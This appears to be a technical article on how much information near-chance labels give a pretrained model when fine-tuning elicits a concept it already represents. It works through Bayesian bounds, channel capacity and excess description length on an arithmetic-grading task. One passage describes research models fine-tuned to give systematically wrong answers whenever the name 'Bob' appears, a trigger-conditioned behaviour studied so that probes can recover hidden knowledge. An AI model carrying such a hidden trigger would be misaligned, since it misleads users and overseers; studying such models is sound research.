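# How much label information a pretrained model needs when its supervision is barely better than chance

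## What does it mean for labels to be nearly uninformative and for a model to know a concept already?

A large language model picks up most of its abilities in pretraining, when developers train it to predict text from a huge and varied collection. They then steer it towards particular tasks with a much smaller amount of human judgement, often in the form of labels that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Good labels are easy to get for easy tasks, but on hard tasks the people who write them may be right only slightly more often than a coin flip would be, which is what *near-chance supervision* means. Such labels can still be useful if the model already represents the distinction the supervisor is trying to make. The labels then only have to indicate which of the model's many distinctions is the wanted one, and that can take far less information than teaching the model a new one.

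Suppose a model has to judge whether worked solutions to arithmetic word problems are correct, answering True or False. In one problem, Arnel has ten boxes with the same number of pencils in each. According to the solution, he shared 5 × 8 = 40 pencils with his friends, so he had 10 + 40 = 50 in all and each box held 5. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) built this task for *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* from GSM8K, a public set of school-level word problems, with 2,560 solutions for training and 2,971 for testing. Suppose also that the model's supervisor labels about 55% of the solutions correctly. The training set then has about 1,408 right labels and 1,152 wrong ones, with nothing to show which are wrong.

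That supervisor is hypothetical, but real people can be this inaccurate. Wen and colleagues hired five annotators to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs and 53.8% of the time on 48 training pairs. With only 48 pairs, 53.8% is statistically hard to distinguish from guessing.

### The terms, on the arithmetic case

A *pretrained* or *base model* has finished pretraining but has not gone through post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model for particular uses (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The arithmetic experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open base model that continues whatever text it receives. *Prompting* means choosing that text. For example, one can print the problem and the solution, add "I think this Claim is", and see whether the model gives a higher probability to True or to False.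 A *zero-shot* prompt contains no labelled examples, while a *few-shot* prompt shows some first. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas *fine-tuning* changes them, for instance by training the model on the 2,560 labelled solutions three times.

A *binary label* takes one of two values, here True or False. A *golden label* is one that the experimenters treat as the ground truth. For the arithmetic task, Wen and colleagues checked the final answer and had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare the intermediate steps with GSM8K's own solution. The golden labels therefore depend partly on a model's judgement, and they mark whether the whole solution is correct, not just whether the final number is right.

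*Accuracy* is the share of labels that match the golden ones, and the *edge*, written γ, is accuracy minus one half. The 55% supervisor has an edge of 0.05, compared with 0 for a coin and 0.5 for golden labels. These are useful measures of how informative labels are only if True and False are about equally common. If nine in ten solutions are correct, a supervisor who always answers True is 90% accurate, even though the labels carry no information about which solutions are correct.

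A *bit* is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. *Entropy* is the average number of bits it takes to settle an uncertain outcome. For an outcome with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which gives 1 bit for a fair coin and about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the same idea for single labels: if a model gave probability q to the label that turned up, that label costs −log₂ q bits to transmit. A label the model gave even odds costs one bit, and a label it was 90% sure of costs about 0.15.

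Each label from the 55% supervisor carries less than a hundredth of a bit of information about whether the solution is correct. This is the quantity that matters, and it is easy to confuse with the entropy of the labels. A list of coin tosses has the highest entropy a list of binary labels can have, a full bit each, but contains no information about arithmetic.

### Three signs that a concept is latent

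A *latent concept* is a distinction that the pretrained model already represents and could apply, whether or not it does so when asked. This definition depends on what "represents" and "could" mean, which researchers have tried to determine by experiment.

The most direct sign that a model already knows a concept comes from its activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. A researcher can train a small classifier, or *probe*, to predict some property from them. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 three-digit sums and selected 800, half of which the model got wrong. They then trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct answer. In the late layers, the best probes were right more than 90% of the time, so they must have been right on most of the sums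 the model got wrong.

Sun and colleagues checked whether the probe, rather than the model, was doing the addition. Other probes trained at layer 5 of 26 could recover the two numbers to be added almost perfectly, but the true sum only became recoverable much deeper in the network. If the probe could add, it could have computed the sum from the numbers available at layer 5. They conclude only that the activations hold partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probe refines and the model's output stage may fail to use. They also found that a plain linear regression probe did badly at every layer, while a probe designed to detect digits arranged around a circle did well, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a concept is missing.

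Prompting is an easier way to get evidence that a model already knows a concept. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B four example solutions to the arithmetic task, labeled True or False at random. Its accuracy rose by about 10 points over the zero-shot prompt, to roughly 61%. With sixteen golden labels in the prompt, it reached about 68%. Random labels can't have taught the model what a correct solution looks like, so at least those first ten points came from something it already had.

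The remaining sign that a model already knows a concept is that very little training brings it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training between 10 and 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a typical model, recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. So few parameters leave little room to store a new skill. *Bits That Count* measures in bits how much a model absorbs in training, and its lowest figure is a few bits in a single example. The effect also disappears in smaller models, as one would expect. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on as few as 29 worked reasoning traces brought out substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter model, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse.

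The best evidence for the arithmetic case is a training run with no outside labels. Wen and colleagues had the base model label the solutions itself, under the constraint that two different answers to one problem can't both be true, and then fine-tuned it on those labels. It reached 77.0% on the test set, against 78.1% after fine-tuning on golden labels. Nobody had told the model which solutions were correct, so it must have supplied nearly all of that information itself. But Shrivastava and colleagues found that a golden training set more than ten times larger added about another 10 points, and some of that gain may well be skill the model didn't already have.

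### Why a bad zero-shot score proves little

The same base model scored 48% zero-shot on the arithmetic task. One would conclude from that score alone that the model can't tell a correct solution from a wrong one.

A zero-shot score depends on whether the model has the concept, whether it could tell from the prompt that this concept was wanted, and whether the prompt's format got in the way. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that the prompts in the original experiments ended in a stray space, which in Llama's training text mostly comes before a number. Deleting the space improved the zero-shot scores a little and the scores with random examples rather more. Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent capability may look the same as an absent one from behaviour alone. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note that people have brought out latent capabilities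 in numerous models, sometimes long after release.

Researchers can also deliberately create a gap between what a model knows and what it outputs. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. In the addition task, a "Bob" prompt called for the answer True only when the first digit of the stated sum was one too high. Probes trained without any "Bob" prompts still picked out the right answers in those prompts. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference between the truthful and untruthful settings, measured by how well a score ranks true items above false ones.

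A claim that a model knows something is therefore a claim about both the model and the method used to read it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge this way. For each question, it collects plausible right and wrong answers and scores them with a method that uses the model. The model's knowledge of the answer, relative to that method, is the fraction of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The paper compares methods that use only the model's output probabilities with a probe on its activations, across about 1,700 factual questions and three open models. Measured knowledge was higher with the probe in every model, by 40% on average, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Models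 can therefore have knowledge that doesn't appear in their outputs, but the amount depends heavily on the model, so it needs to be checked for each new concept.

### Two jobs that labels do

Labels can teach a learner a rule it doesn't know. For example, a model that has never seen the marking scheme for an obscure exam has to work it out from marked papers. If a learner already knows several rules, labels can also show which one applies. A maths teacher looking at a pile of ticked and crossed solutions can quickly tell that the ticks mean "correct" rather than "neatly written".

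In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan, Gao and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning in few-shot prompts, using 16 classification datasets and three families of models. They isolated recognition by giving the examples random labels, so that only the inputs and the label words could help. They isolated learning by removing the instructions and replacing the label words with arbitrary symbols, so that only the pairing of inputs and labels could help. With eight randomly labelled examples, even the smallest model in the GPT-3 family beat chance by about 10 points, and bigger models or more examples barely improved the random-label scores. With arbitrary symbols, scores rose steadily with both model size and number of examples. The recognition result is consistent with *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023), which models pretraining as training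 on a mixture of many tasks and proves that, under mild assumptions, the right task can then be identified from examples in a prompt.

Pan and colleagues' notion of recognition is too narrow here because it ignores which label goes with which input, and those pairings can also select among rules the model already knows. For example, "correct throughout" and "arrives at the right number" both label the same solutions with the same two words, and they give different labels only when a solution reaches the right number through a faulty step. Only labels on those solutions can separate the two concepts, however accurate the other labels are. Pan and colleagues concede something close to this when they say that success with arbitrary symbols might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern to a concept it already had.

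In training, as opposed to prompting, *elicitation* usually means getting a model to use a capability or concept it already has, and *teaching* means giving it one that it lacked. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between making behaviour within the model's reach more reliable and extending that reach. It adds that fine-tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning can each do either, so the training method alone doesn't show which has happened.

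### An exchange between prior knowledge and labels

A model's *prior* is how strongly it favours each candidate concept before it sees any labels. If the model could apply 1,024 concepts to worked solutions and favours none of them, picking one takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If it already places half of its prior on "correct throughout", picking that concept takes only one bit. If it lacks the concept, the labels must supply the rule itself, however many bits that takes.

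Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, is a real case that needs exactly one bit of label information. It trains a probe without labels by requiring the probe's outputs for a statement and the statement's negation to be consistent. This divides the solutions into two groups but doesn't identify which group is correct. Wen and colleagues ran it on the arithmetic task and got 67%, reporting the better of the two possible readings at the best layer. A user without golden labels would have to find out from the supervisor which group is correct.

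The question is how many labels with an edge of 0.05 it takes to supply the bits that the model's prior doesn't provide, and what the model learns when there are too few.

### Few labels, poor labels and empty labels

Writers on this subject often use "weak supervision" for any of three different situations. The table compares them for the arithmetic task, assuming that the supervisor's errors are random and that half of the solutions are correct.

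| Situation | Example | Labels that are right | Most they can tell about correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 16 golden labels | 16 | 16 bits |
| Poor labels | 2,560 labels at 55% accuracy | about 1,408 | about 18 bits |
| Empty labels | 2,560 coin tosses | about 1,280 | 0 bits |

Sixteen perfect labels are roughly equivalent to 2,560 labels of which 45% are wrong. The risk with the sixteen is that none of them falls on a solution where the rival concepts disagree. Each of the 2,560 is almost uninformative by itself, but the correct labels follow a pattern and the errors don't. A model that already knows the concept "correct throughout" can test it against the labels and will find that it matches about 1,408 of them, whereas an unrelated rule will match about 1,280, give or take 25. A model that lacks the concept has no such rule to test and must build one from the noisy labels.

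Adding more random labels doesn't make them informative. Donoway and colleagues show that when labels are random, a model learns nothing from them, on average, that helps it predict new ones. This is consistent with the ten points that random labels added on the arithmetic task, because the model can also learn from a labelled example what problems and solutions look like and that the answer should be True or False.

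The table's assumption about errors matters a lot. Wen and colleagues took labels their base model had produced for itself, made a second set by randomly corrupting labels until it was equally accurate, and used each set in prompts. The model's own labels worked substantially better, and they suspect this is because the mistakes agreed with the model's understanding of the task. Patterned mistakes can also do harm. A supervisor who mislabels a random 45% of solutions and one who marks every long solution correct might both be 55% accurate, but the only pattern to find in the first supervisor's labels is correctness, while the pattern in the second's is length.

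## How many near-chance labels does it take to pick one concept out of many?

Random label errors are the easier kind to handle, because a model that already has the right concept can find it by counting how many labels each candidate concept matches. The number of labels it needs depends on how many bits of uncertainty the prior leaves about the concept and what fraction of a bit each label supplies. Both quantities have exact formulas if the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

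### Counting matches

Each candidate concept c labels every possible solution True or False. The model's prior gives c a weight π(c), and the weights sum to one. One candidate, c*, is the concept the supervisor is trying to apply. Each label agrees with c* with probability ½ + γ, and errors on different solutions are independent.

Suppose a concept matches m of the n labels. If it were the intended concept, those labels would have had probability (½ + γ)^m (½ − γ)^(n−m). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior to give the posterior, which is the weight the concept deserves once the labels are in:

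posterior(c) ∝ π(c) (½ + γ)^m (½ − γ)^(n−m).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each concept's score by the total over all candidates turns the scores into probabilities. *How Well do Bayes Methods Work for On-Line Prediction of {±1} values?* (Haussler and Barron, 1992) treats this as one of its standard cases, with a known error rate.

Apart from the prior, the odds between two concepts depend only on how many more labels one matches than the other. Each extra match multiplies the odds by (½ + γ)/(½ − γ), or about 1.22 when labels are 55% accurate. Over the 2,560 labels of the arithmetic task, "correct throughout" should match about 128 more labels than an unrelated rule, which multiplies the odds in its favor by more than 100 billion. Even if the difference is two standard deviations smaller than expected, it still multiplies them by about 90,000.

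Golden labels can identify a concept much faster. Suppose only one of 1,024 concepts counts a certain solution as correct. If the solution's golden label is True, that single label identifies the concept, which Donoway and colleagues call *hypothesis collapse*. A binary label still supplies at most one bit on average, because a learner that considers every concept equally likely would expect this outcome only once in 1,024 times. A near-chance label can't produce such a collapse, because one 55% label changes the odds between two concepts by a factor of at most 1.22, or 0.29 bits, whichever solution is labelled.

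### The information in one label

The average is much lower than 0.29 bits, because the wrong labels push the other way. To find it, take a learner that is evenly split on whether a solution is correct. It faces a full bit of uncertainty about what the label will be. If it had known the true concept it would still have been unsure, because the supervisor makes mistakes, and this leftover uncertainty is h(½ + γ), where h is the entropy of a two-way outcome. The difference is what the label tells the learner about the concept:

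C = 1 − h(½ + γ).

Communication engineers know C as the capacity of a channel that flips each bit with probability ½ − γ. Entropy peaks at one half, so its slope there is zero, and the first term that matters in an expansion around that point is the squared one:

C ≈ (2/ln 2) γ² ≈ 2.89γ² bits.

At an edge of 0.05, the exact value is 0.00723 bits and the approximation gives 0.00721. Because information per label grows with the square of the edge, halving the edge means collecting four times as many labels.

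C is also the most information a label can supply, and a label supplies that much only when the learner is evenly split on whether the solution is correct. If concepts with 90% of the posterior probability already agree that the solution is correct, a label that is right 55% of the time supplies about 0.0026 bits, just over a third of the maximum. If all the plausible concepts agree on a solution, labeling it supplies no information.

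### How many bits the prior leaves open

The other half of the calculation concerns the prior. A convenient measure here is code length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. Suppose a learner predicts each label before seeing it and updates afterward, and we count the bits needed to encode each label given its prediction. Haussler and Barron compare this learner with an "omniscient scientist" who knows the true concept from the start but can't foresee which labels will be wrong.

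The Bayesian learner's total cost is −log₂ P(labels), where P(labels) averages over all the concepts, weighted by the prior. One term in that average is π(c*) P(labels | c*), and the other terms can't be negative. So P(labels) is at least π(c*) P(labels | c*), and taking logarithms gives

learner's cost ≤ scientist's cost + log₂(1/π(c*)).

The last term is the most that not knowing the concept can add to the total, regardless of the number or order of the labels. With 1,024 equally weighted concepts, it is 10 bits.

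On the arithmetic task, the scientist would need about 18.5 fewer bits to encode the 2,560 near-chance labels than if they were treated as coin tosses. A learner that starts with 1,024 equally weighted candidates would need at most 10 more bits than the scientist, because it has to find out which candidate applies, so it would still use at least about 8.5 fewer bits than coin tosses require. If the concept's prior weight were one in a million, finding it could take about 20 bits, which would cancel the whole reduction.

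The prior, then, fixes how many bits the labels must supply, and the noise fixes how many labels it takes to supply them. Dividing one by the other gives a first estimate of the number of labels:

n ≈ log₂(1/π(c*)) / C.

| Label accuracy | Edge γ | Bits per label | Labels for 10 bits | Labels for 4,096 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1 | 10 | 4,096 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.531 | 19 | 7,700 |
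| 60% | 0.10 | 0.0290 | 344 | 141,000 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.00723 | 1,384 | 570,000 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 0.000289 | 34,700 | 14 million |

The last column is for a model that lacks the concept. Suppose the right verdict depends on twelve yes-or-no features of a solution, with no pattern to how they combine. The rule is then a list of 2¹² = 4,096 separate verdicts, and specifying it takes 4,096 bits. At 55% accuracy, that requires about 570,000 labels, while a model that only has to choose from a list of 1,024 concepts needs 1,384. A training set of 2,560 near-chance labels is nearly twice the smaller number but less than 1% of the larger one.

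Nobody has counted the concepts a language model could apply to worked solutions, and 1,024 is only a convenient number, but the estimate isn't very sensitive to it. A million equally weighted candidates need 20 bits, which doubles the labels to about 2,770. Angluin and Laird (1988) stress the same point about their own bound in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, where the number of labels also grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. Their learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, which is also the rule with the highest posterior if all the rules start with equal weight. The method doesn't require knowing the error rate, only that it is below one half.

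### Why 1,384 labels may not be enough

Dividing 10 bits by C treats every label as if it delivered its full capacity and the learner wasted none of it. A standard result in information theory, *Fano's inequality*, shows what such a calculation can and can't establish. For N equally likely concepts, any procedure whatever for picking one from n labels has an error probability of at least

1 − (nC + 1)/log₂ N.

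With 692 labels at 55% accuracy, the learner has received at most 5 of the 10 bits it needs, so by Fano's inequality it has at least a 40% chance of picking the wrong concept. A sharper version of the inequality implies that no learner can reduce that chance to 5% with fewer than about 1,275 labels. Fano's inequality only limits how well a learner can do, so it doesn't guarantee that a learner with 1,384 labels will succeed.

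How reliably 1,384 labels would identify the true concept depends on how the concepts overlap. Suppose the 1,023 rivals each disagree with the true concept on half of the solutions, in unrelated ways. The true concept should then match about 761 of the labels and a typical rival 692, but with so many rivals, the luckiest will probably match about 752. The true concept's count also varies by about 18 either way, so under a normal approximation it matches the most labels only about two times in three. Reaching 95% takes about 2,500 labels. A cruder argument, which adds up each rival's chance of beating the true concept, shows that about 4,000 labels guarantee 95% however the rivals overlap with one another. The idealised figure of 1,384 is right to within a factor of three, which is close enough to judge whether a few thousand labels could plausibly work.

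The user may also not need to identify the concept exactly. Angluin and Laird only ask for a rule that is wrong on at most a small fraction of new cases, since a near-copy of the right rule is nearly as good and hard to tell from it. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, analyse a learner that predicts each new label by a vote among the concepts, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of choosing one concept. When the true concept is drawn from the prior, no other method makes fewer mistakes on average, whereas the single most probable concept can predict quite badly. Their labels contain no errors, so each label rules out every concept that contradicts it, and the information in a label is the logarithm of the factor by which it shrinks the surviving prior weight. Noisy labels never rule out a concept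 completely, but the weighted vote works in the same way.

### What a better prior or a better label saves

Often the practical question is about one rival, a concept that the model finds more natural than the intended one. Suppose the prior favours that rival by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to one. On a solution where the two concepts disagree, an average 55% label moves the odds towards the true concept by

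2γ log₂[(½ + γ)/(½ − γ)] ≈ 0.029 bits.

If the two concepts disagree on half of all solutions, each label provides 0.0145 bits on average, so it takes about 690 labels to offset the false concept's 10-bit lead and make the two equally likely. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the true concept takes about 460 more.

Overcoming a 10-bit disadvantage against a single competing concept takes half as many labels as picking one concept out of 1,024 that start out equal. Picking from 1,024 takes more because a few of the 1,023 competitors almost always match the labels unusually well by chance, whereas a single competitor named in advance usually matches about as well as expected.

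The share of solutions on which the concepts differ matters at least as much as the size of the lead. If "correct throughout" and "arrives at the right number" differ on only one solution in twenty, the same 10-bit lead takes about 6,900 labels instead of 690, because nineteen out of twenty labels don't help choose between them. A supervisor who could find the solutions where they differ and label only those would need about 345. Choosing what to label can therefore save far more effort than a modest improvement in accuracy would.

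Another option is to buy more accurate labels. A label that is 95% accurate supplies 0.714 bits, about as much as 99 labels that are 55% accurate. At least for selecting a concept, an expert who is 95% accurate is therefore a better deal than an annotator who is 55% accurate if the expert charges less than about 99 times as much per label.

If 99 independent annotators judge the same solution, each with 55% accuracy, their majority is right only about 84% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 270 annotators. Early votes make later ones partly predictable, so 99 votes on one solution supply only about half a bit of information, while 99 votes spread over different solutions can supply the full 0.71 bits. A model that already has the candidate concepts can combine evidence across solutions, so the supervisor does better to label many solutions once than to label a few repeatedly.

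### When only the polarity is missing

In the most favourable case, such as contrast-consistent search, the labels only have to determine the *polarity*, a single bit specifying which of two groups is correct. Every label counts as a vote. A True label on a solution in group A is a vote for A, and so is a False label on a solution in group B.

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent outcomes is likely to stray from its expected value, bounds the chance that the majority is wrong by exp(−2nγ²). Setting this to 5% at an edge of 0.05 gives

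n = ln 20 / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 600 labels.

This figure is safe but higher than necessary. By a normal approximation, about 270 labels are needed, the same as for the annotators judging one solution, because the calculation is the same. The idealised division gives only 1/C ≈ 138 labels, and with that many the majority would still be wrong about 12% of the time.

Castelli and Cover worked out the value of labels in this situation in the 1990s, well before anyone had a pretrained language model to apply it to. As *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of theoretical results, explains, their 1995 paper assumes that a learner has unlimited unlabelled data, drawn from a mixture of two classes, and that this data is enough to work out the two components of the mixture. Labels then have one job left, which is to say which component is which class. The learner compares how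 probable the labelled examples are under the two possible assignments and takes the more probable one. Its error, beyond what even a perfect classifier would make, falls exponentially with the number of labels n:

excess error ≤ exp(n ln B + o(n)), where B = 2√(η(1 − η)) ∫ √(f₁(x) f₂(x)) dx.

Here η is the share of the first class, f₁ and f₂ describe how the examples in each class are distributed, and o(n) collects terms that grow more slowly than n. B measures how much the classes overlap, from 0 when they share no examples to 1 when they are equally common and indistinguishable. In the original setting the overlap comes from examples that could belong to either class, but random labelling errors have the same effect. For equally common classes and labels that are correct 55% of the time, B is 0.995, so each label cuts the leading term by half a per cent, and it takes about 600 labels to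 bring it down to 5%, almost exactly the Hoeffding figure.

Without this kind of prior knowledge, error typically falls only as 1/√n, so an exponential rate is a large gain, though less so near chance. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* warns that exponential guarantees depend on the label probabilities staying away from one half. As they approach it, even deciding which cluster belongs to which class can fall back to the slower rate. With 600 labels, for example, the majority gets the polarity right more than 99% of the time if the labels are 55% accurate, but only about 69% of the time if they are 51% accurate. At 51%, the Hoeffding bound requires about 15,000 labels.

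Castelli and Cover also assume that the groups found without labels are exactly right. In *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018) drop that assumption and allow more than two classes. In their analysis, majority voting still matches classes to regions correctly when the learned boundaries are somewhat off, as long as the right class remains the most common in each region. The number of labels their guarantee requires grows as one over the squared gap between the right class and its closest competitor.

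Suppose the model's grouping is right on 90% of solutions and the supervisor's errors are independent of the model's. The labels then agree with the model's grouping 54% of the time instead of 55%, which raises the number of labels needed by a little over half. More labels only settle which group is which, so the 10% of solutions that the model put in the wrong group stay there. The constants in the theorem are too loose for planning. For two equally common classes and labels that are right 55% of the time, the formula of Dan and colleagues gives roughly 13,000 labels for 95% confidence, when about 270 would be enough.

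With more than two classes, the learner needs more than one bit to match labels to groups. A marking scheme's ten grades can be matched to ten groups in 10! ways, so identifying the right match takes about 22 bits. The learner also has to see examples from all ten groups. Dan and colleagues compare this to collecting a full set of coupons, which takes on the order of K log K draws for K classes.

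### What the estimate takes for granted

All of this assumes that the intended concept is on the model's list. If it isn't, the posterior can still become almost certain of whichever candidate agrees with the labels most often. If that candidate matches 54% of the labels and the intended concept would match 55%, the learner would need to know the supervisor's accuracy quite precisely to notice that the candidate falls short.

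The concept also needs a reasonable share of the prior. If its weight is 2⁻⁴⁰, finding it would take about 5,500 labels at 55% accuracy, even by the idealised formula. Haussler and colleagues consider a learner whose prior differs from the true frequencies of the target concepts, and their bound on its mistakes gains a penalty that increases with the distance between the two. For a real model, one can only estimate a concept's weight by measuring how many bits training takes.

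The most important assumption here is that errors are independent. If the supervisor's mistakes follow a rival concept, more labels also add evidence for that rival. Even if several annotators merely share the same misunderstandings, 2,560 labels supply less information than 2,560 separate judgements would. In the extreme case, which Angluin and Laird contrast with their random errors, an adversary controls some fraction of the examples and may choose them to do the most damage. Kearns and Li showed in 1987 that, for a very wide range of rule families, no algorithm can succeed once that fraction reaches the error rate the user is willing to accept. A few per cent of malicious examples can therefore make high accuracy impossible however many labels are collected, whereas a learner can recover from 45% random errors by collecting more.

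Whether fine-tuning or prompting behaves like Bayesian updating is harder to judge. A Bayesian learner reaches the same posterior whatever order the labels come in. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) build a theory that uses the pretrained model as the prior and requires that order be similarly irrelevant. They say it is unclear how well learning from examples in a prompt meets that requirement, but defend the requirement as a first approximation. A network fine-tuned on the same 2,560 labels over several passes can also start to memorise the 1,152 wrong ones, which a Bayesian learner restricted to its list of concepts can't do.

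The choice of learning rule changes the count as well. Qiu and colleagues analyse a rule that scores each possible labelling by its accuracy on the training labels minus a penalty,

√[(2 log₂(1/P) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N],

where P is the labelling's prior probability, N is the number of labels and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Take δ = 5%, 55% labels, and a rival that holds nearly all of the prior and disagrees with the true concept on half of the solutions. If the true concept has a prior of about one in 1,000, it overtakes the rival after about 1,430 labels, compared with 690 under Bayesian updating. The more cautious rule needs twice as many labels for the same prior and the same supervisor. Searching the list can be a problem too, since Angluin and Laird show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general. A pretrained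 model that already represents the concept may escape that search, but gradient descent doesn't work through a list of candidates, and nothing in the theory ensures that it ends up on the one with the most matches.

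## How can one tell whether training elicited a concept or taught it?

The estimates in the previous section depend on how much weight the model's prior gives to the intended concept. Nobody can measure that weight directly in a real model, but a training run gives evidence about it. A model that needs only a few bits from its labels to apply a concept well probably had the concept already, while one that needs thousands probably had to learn it. Donoway and colleagues show how to count those bits from ordinary training logs.

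### Counting the bits a model absorbs

The count starts from *prequential coding*, in which a sender transmits data to a receiver while both train identical predictors. Suppose Alice has the worked solutions and their labels, and Bob has only the solutions. They have copies of the same pretrained model and have agreed on every detail of how to train it.

1. Alice's copy predicts the first label, and she encodes the actual one at a cost of −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability her copy gave it.
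2. Bob's copy makes the same prediction, so he can decode the label.
3. Both train their copies on that label, which keeps the copies identical, and go on to the next solution.

At the end Bob has every label and can repeat whatever further passes Alice made through the data, so he arrives at her final model without receiving a single weight. The total number of bits she sends is the *prequential minimum description length*, or MDL. It is the model's loss on each label just before training on it, added up over the first pass:

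MDL = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where pᵢ₋₁ is the model's prediction after i − 1 labels, xᵢ is the next solution and yᵢ is its label.

Part of this total has nothing to do with learning, because even the finished model can't predict every label with certainty. *Excess description length*, or EDL, subtracts that part:

EDL = MDL − n × L_test,

where n is the number of training labels and L_test is the average number of bits the final model needs for a new label from the same source.

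Suppose a model needs 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 bits to encode eight labels, each measured before the model trains on it. The MDL is 2.5 bits. If the final model needs 0.1 bits per test label, it would need 0.8 bits for eight new labels, so the EDL is 2.5 − 0.8 = 1.7 bits. More than half of that comes from the first label. A Bayesian learner that ends up certain of the intended concept has an average EDL of log₂(1/π(c*)), where π(c*) is its prior weight on that concept. These are the extra bits it needs because it doesn't know the concept at the start. For such a learner, an average EDL of 1.7 bits would mean a prior weight of about 31%.

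EDL depends on how one trains the model, and real training isn't Bayesian. Models usually learn from batches, and Alice has to encode a whole batch before either copy updates. If all eight labels came in one batch and the pretrained model assigned each one even odds, encoding them would take 8 bits. The EDL would then be 7.2 bits, even if later passes brought the model to the same final loss of 0.1. A very low learning rate has a similar effect. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise holding the training algorithm fixed when comparing models or tasks, and a single EDL figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) applies the same accounting to examples in a prompt, where one pass over the text gives the whole sequence of code lengths.

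### How the count grows with more labels

It is more informative to see how EDL changes with the size of the training set. In one of the toy models in Donoway and colleagues' paper, a task consists of K separate pieces of knowledge. Each training example concerns one of them at random, and once the model has seen a piece it saves Δ bits on every later example about it. After n examples,

EDL ≈ KΔ [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

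The table compares this kind of teaching, with 100 pieces of one bit each, to the eight-label example, assuming that any further labels in that example also take 0.1 bits each.

| Labels | Elicitation: total EDL | Elicitation: EDL per label | Teaching: total EDL | Teaching: EDL per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.017 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 179 | 1.7 | 0.0095 | 53 | 0.30 |
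| 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.0017 | 100 | 0.10 |

With eight labels, the model that needs teaching has absorbed less information than the other one, because it has seen at most eight of the hundred pieces that the test set covers. A low total EDL therefore suggests elicitation only if performance has also improved a lot. EDL per label is a better guide. It falls from the start when the concept is elicited. When the concept is taught, it rises until there are about 1.8 labels per piece, then falls as labels begin to repeat what the model already knows. Above 1,000 labels it falls in both cases, so the comparison has to include small training sets.

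A model that is only learning the answer format can produce the same early fall in EDL per label. Suppose the base model gives True and False only 5% of the probability each. Encoding the first label then takes about 4.3 bits, 3.3 of them because the model hasn't yet learned to answer with one of those two words. It can learn that from a few labels, so EDL per label drops quickly even if the model can't do arithmetic and the slow part of the learning is still to come. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer and normalising the model's outputs, which here means comparing True with False and ignoring all other words. The first label would then take one bit. Another option is to show the format in a few-shot prompt before training begins.

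Random labels provide a check on the measurement. A True or False label from a coin toss takes about one bit to encode both before and after training, so EDL should be close to zero however long training lasts. If it is clearly positive, something is wrong with the set-up. EDL can fall below zero if the model memorises its labels and becomes confident about new ones it can't predict. This breaks the proof's assumption that training doesn't make predictions on new examples worse.

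EDL also weights what a model learns by how often it matters. A rule that saves one bit on one solution in twenty saves only 0.05 bits per solution on average. "Correct throughout" and "arrives at the right number" might differ on about one solution in twenty. If so, a model that picked up the wrong concept could have nearly the same EDL as one that picked up the right concept.

### Can one label remove ten bits of uncertainty?

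Donoway and colleagues explain how elicitation can work with so little data using a toy model called hypothesis collapse, in which a single label rules out all but one candidate concept. They call it a confusion to think that a binary label can supply at most one bit. They say that with m candidate rules, the mutual information between a label and the rule behind it can be as large as log₂ m, even if the label has low entropy.

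That is wrong as a general statement. Mutual information is the average amount that one quantity reveals about another, and it can't exceed the entropy of either. The paper's own proof gives the smaller figure, since in it a label with k possible values adds log₂ k bits to EDL, which is one bit for True or False. Its proposition also assumes that exactly one rule fits the observed label and that every possible label fits m/k rules. Both assumptions can hold only when m equals k, so for binary labels the proposition covers only a choice between two rules.

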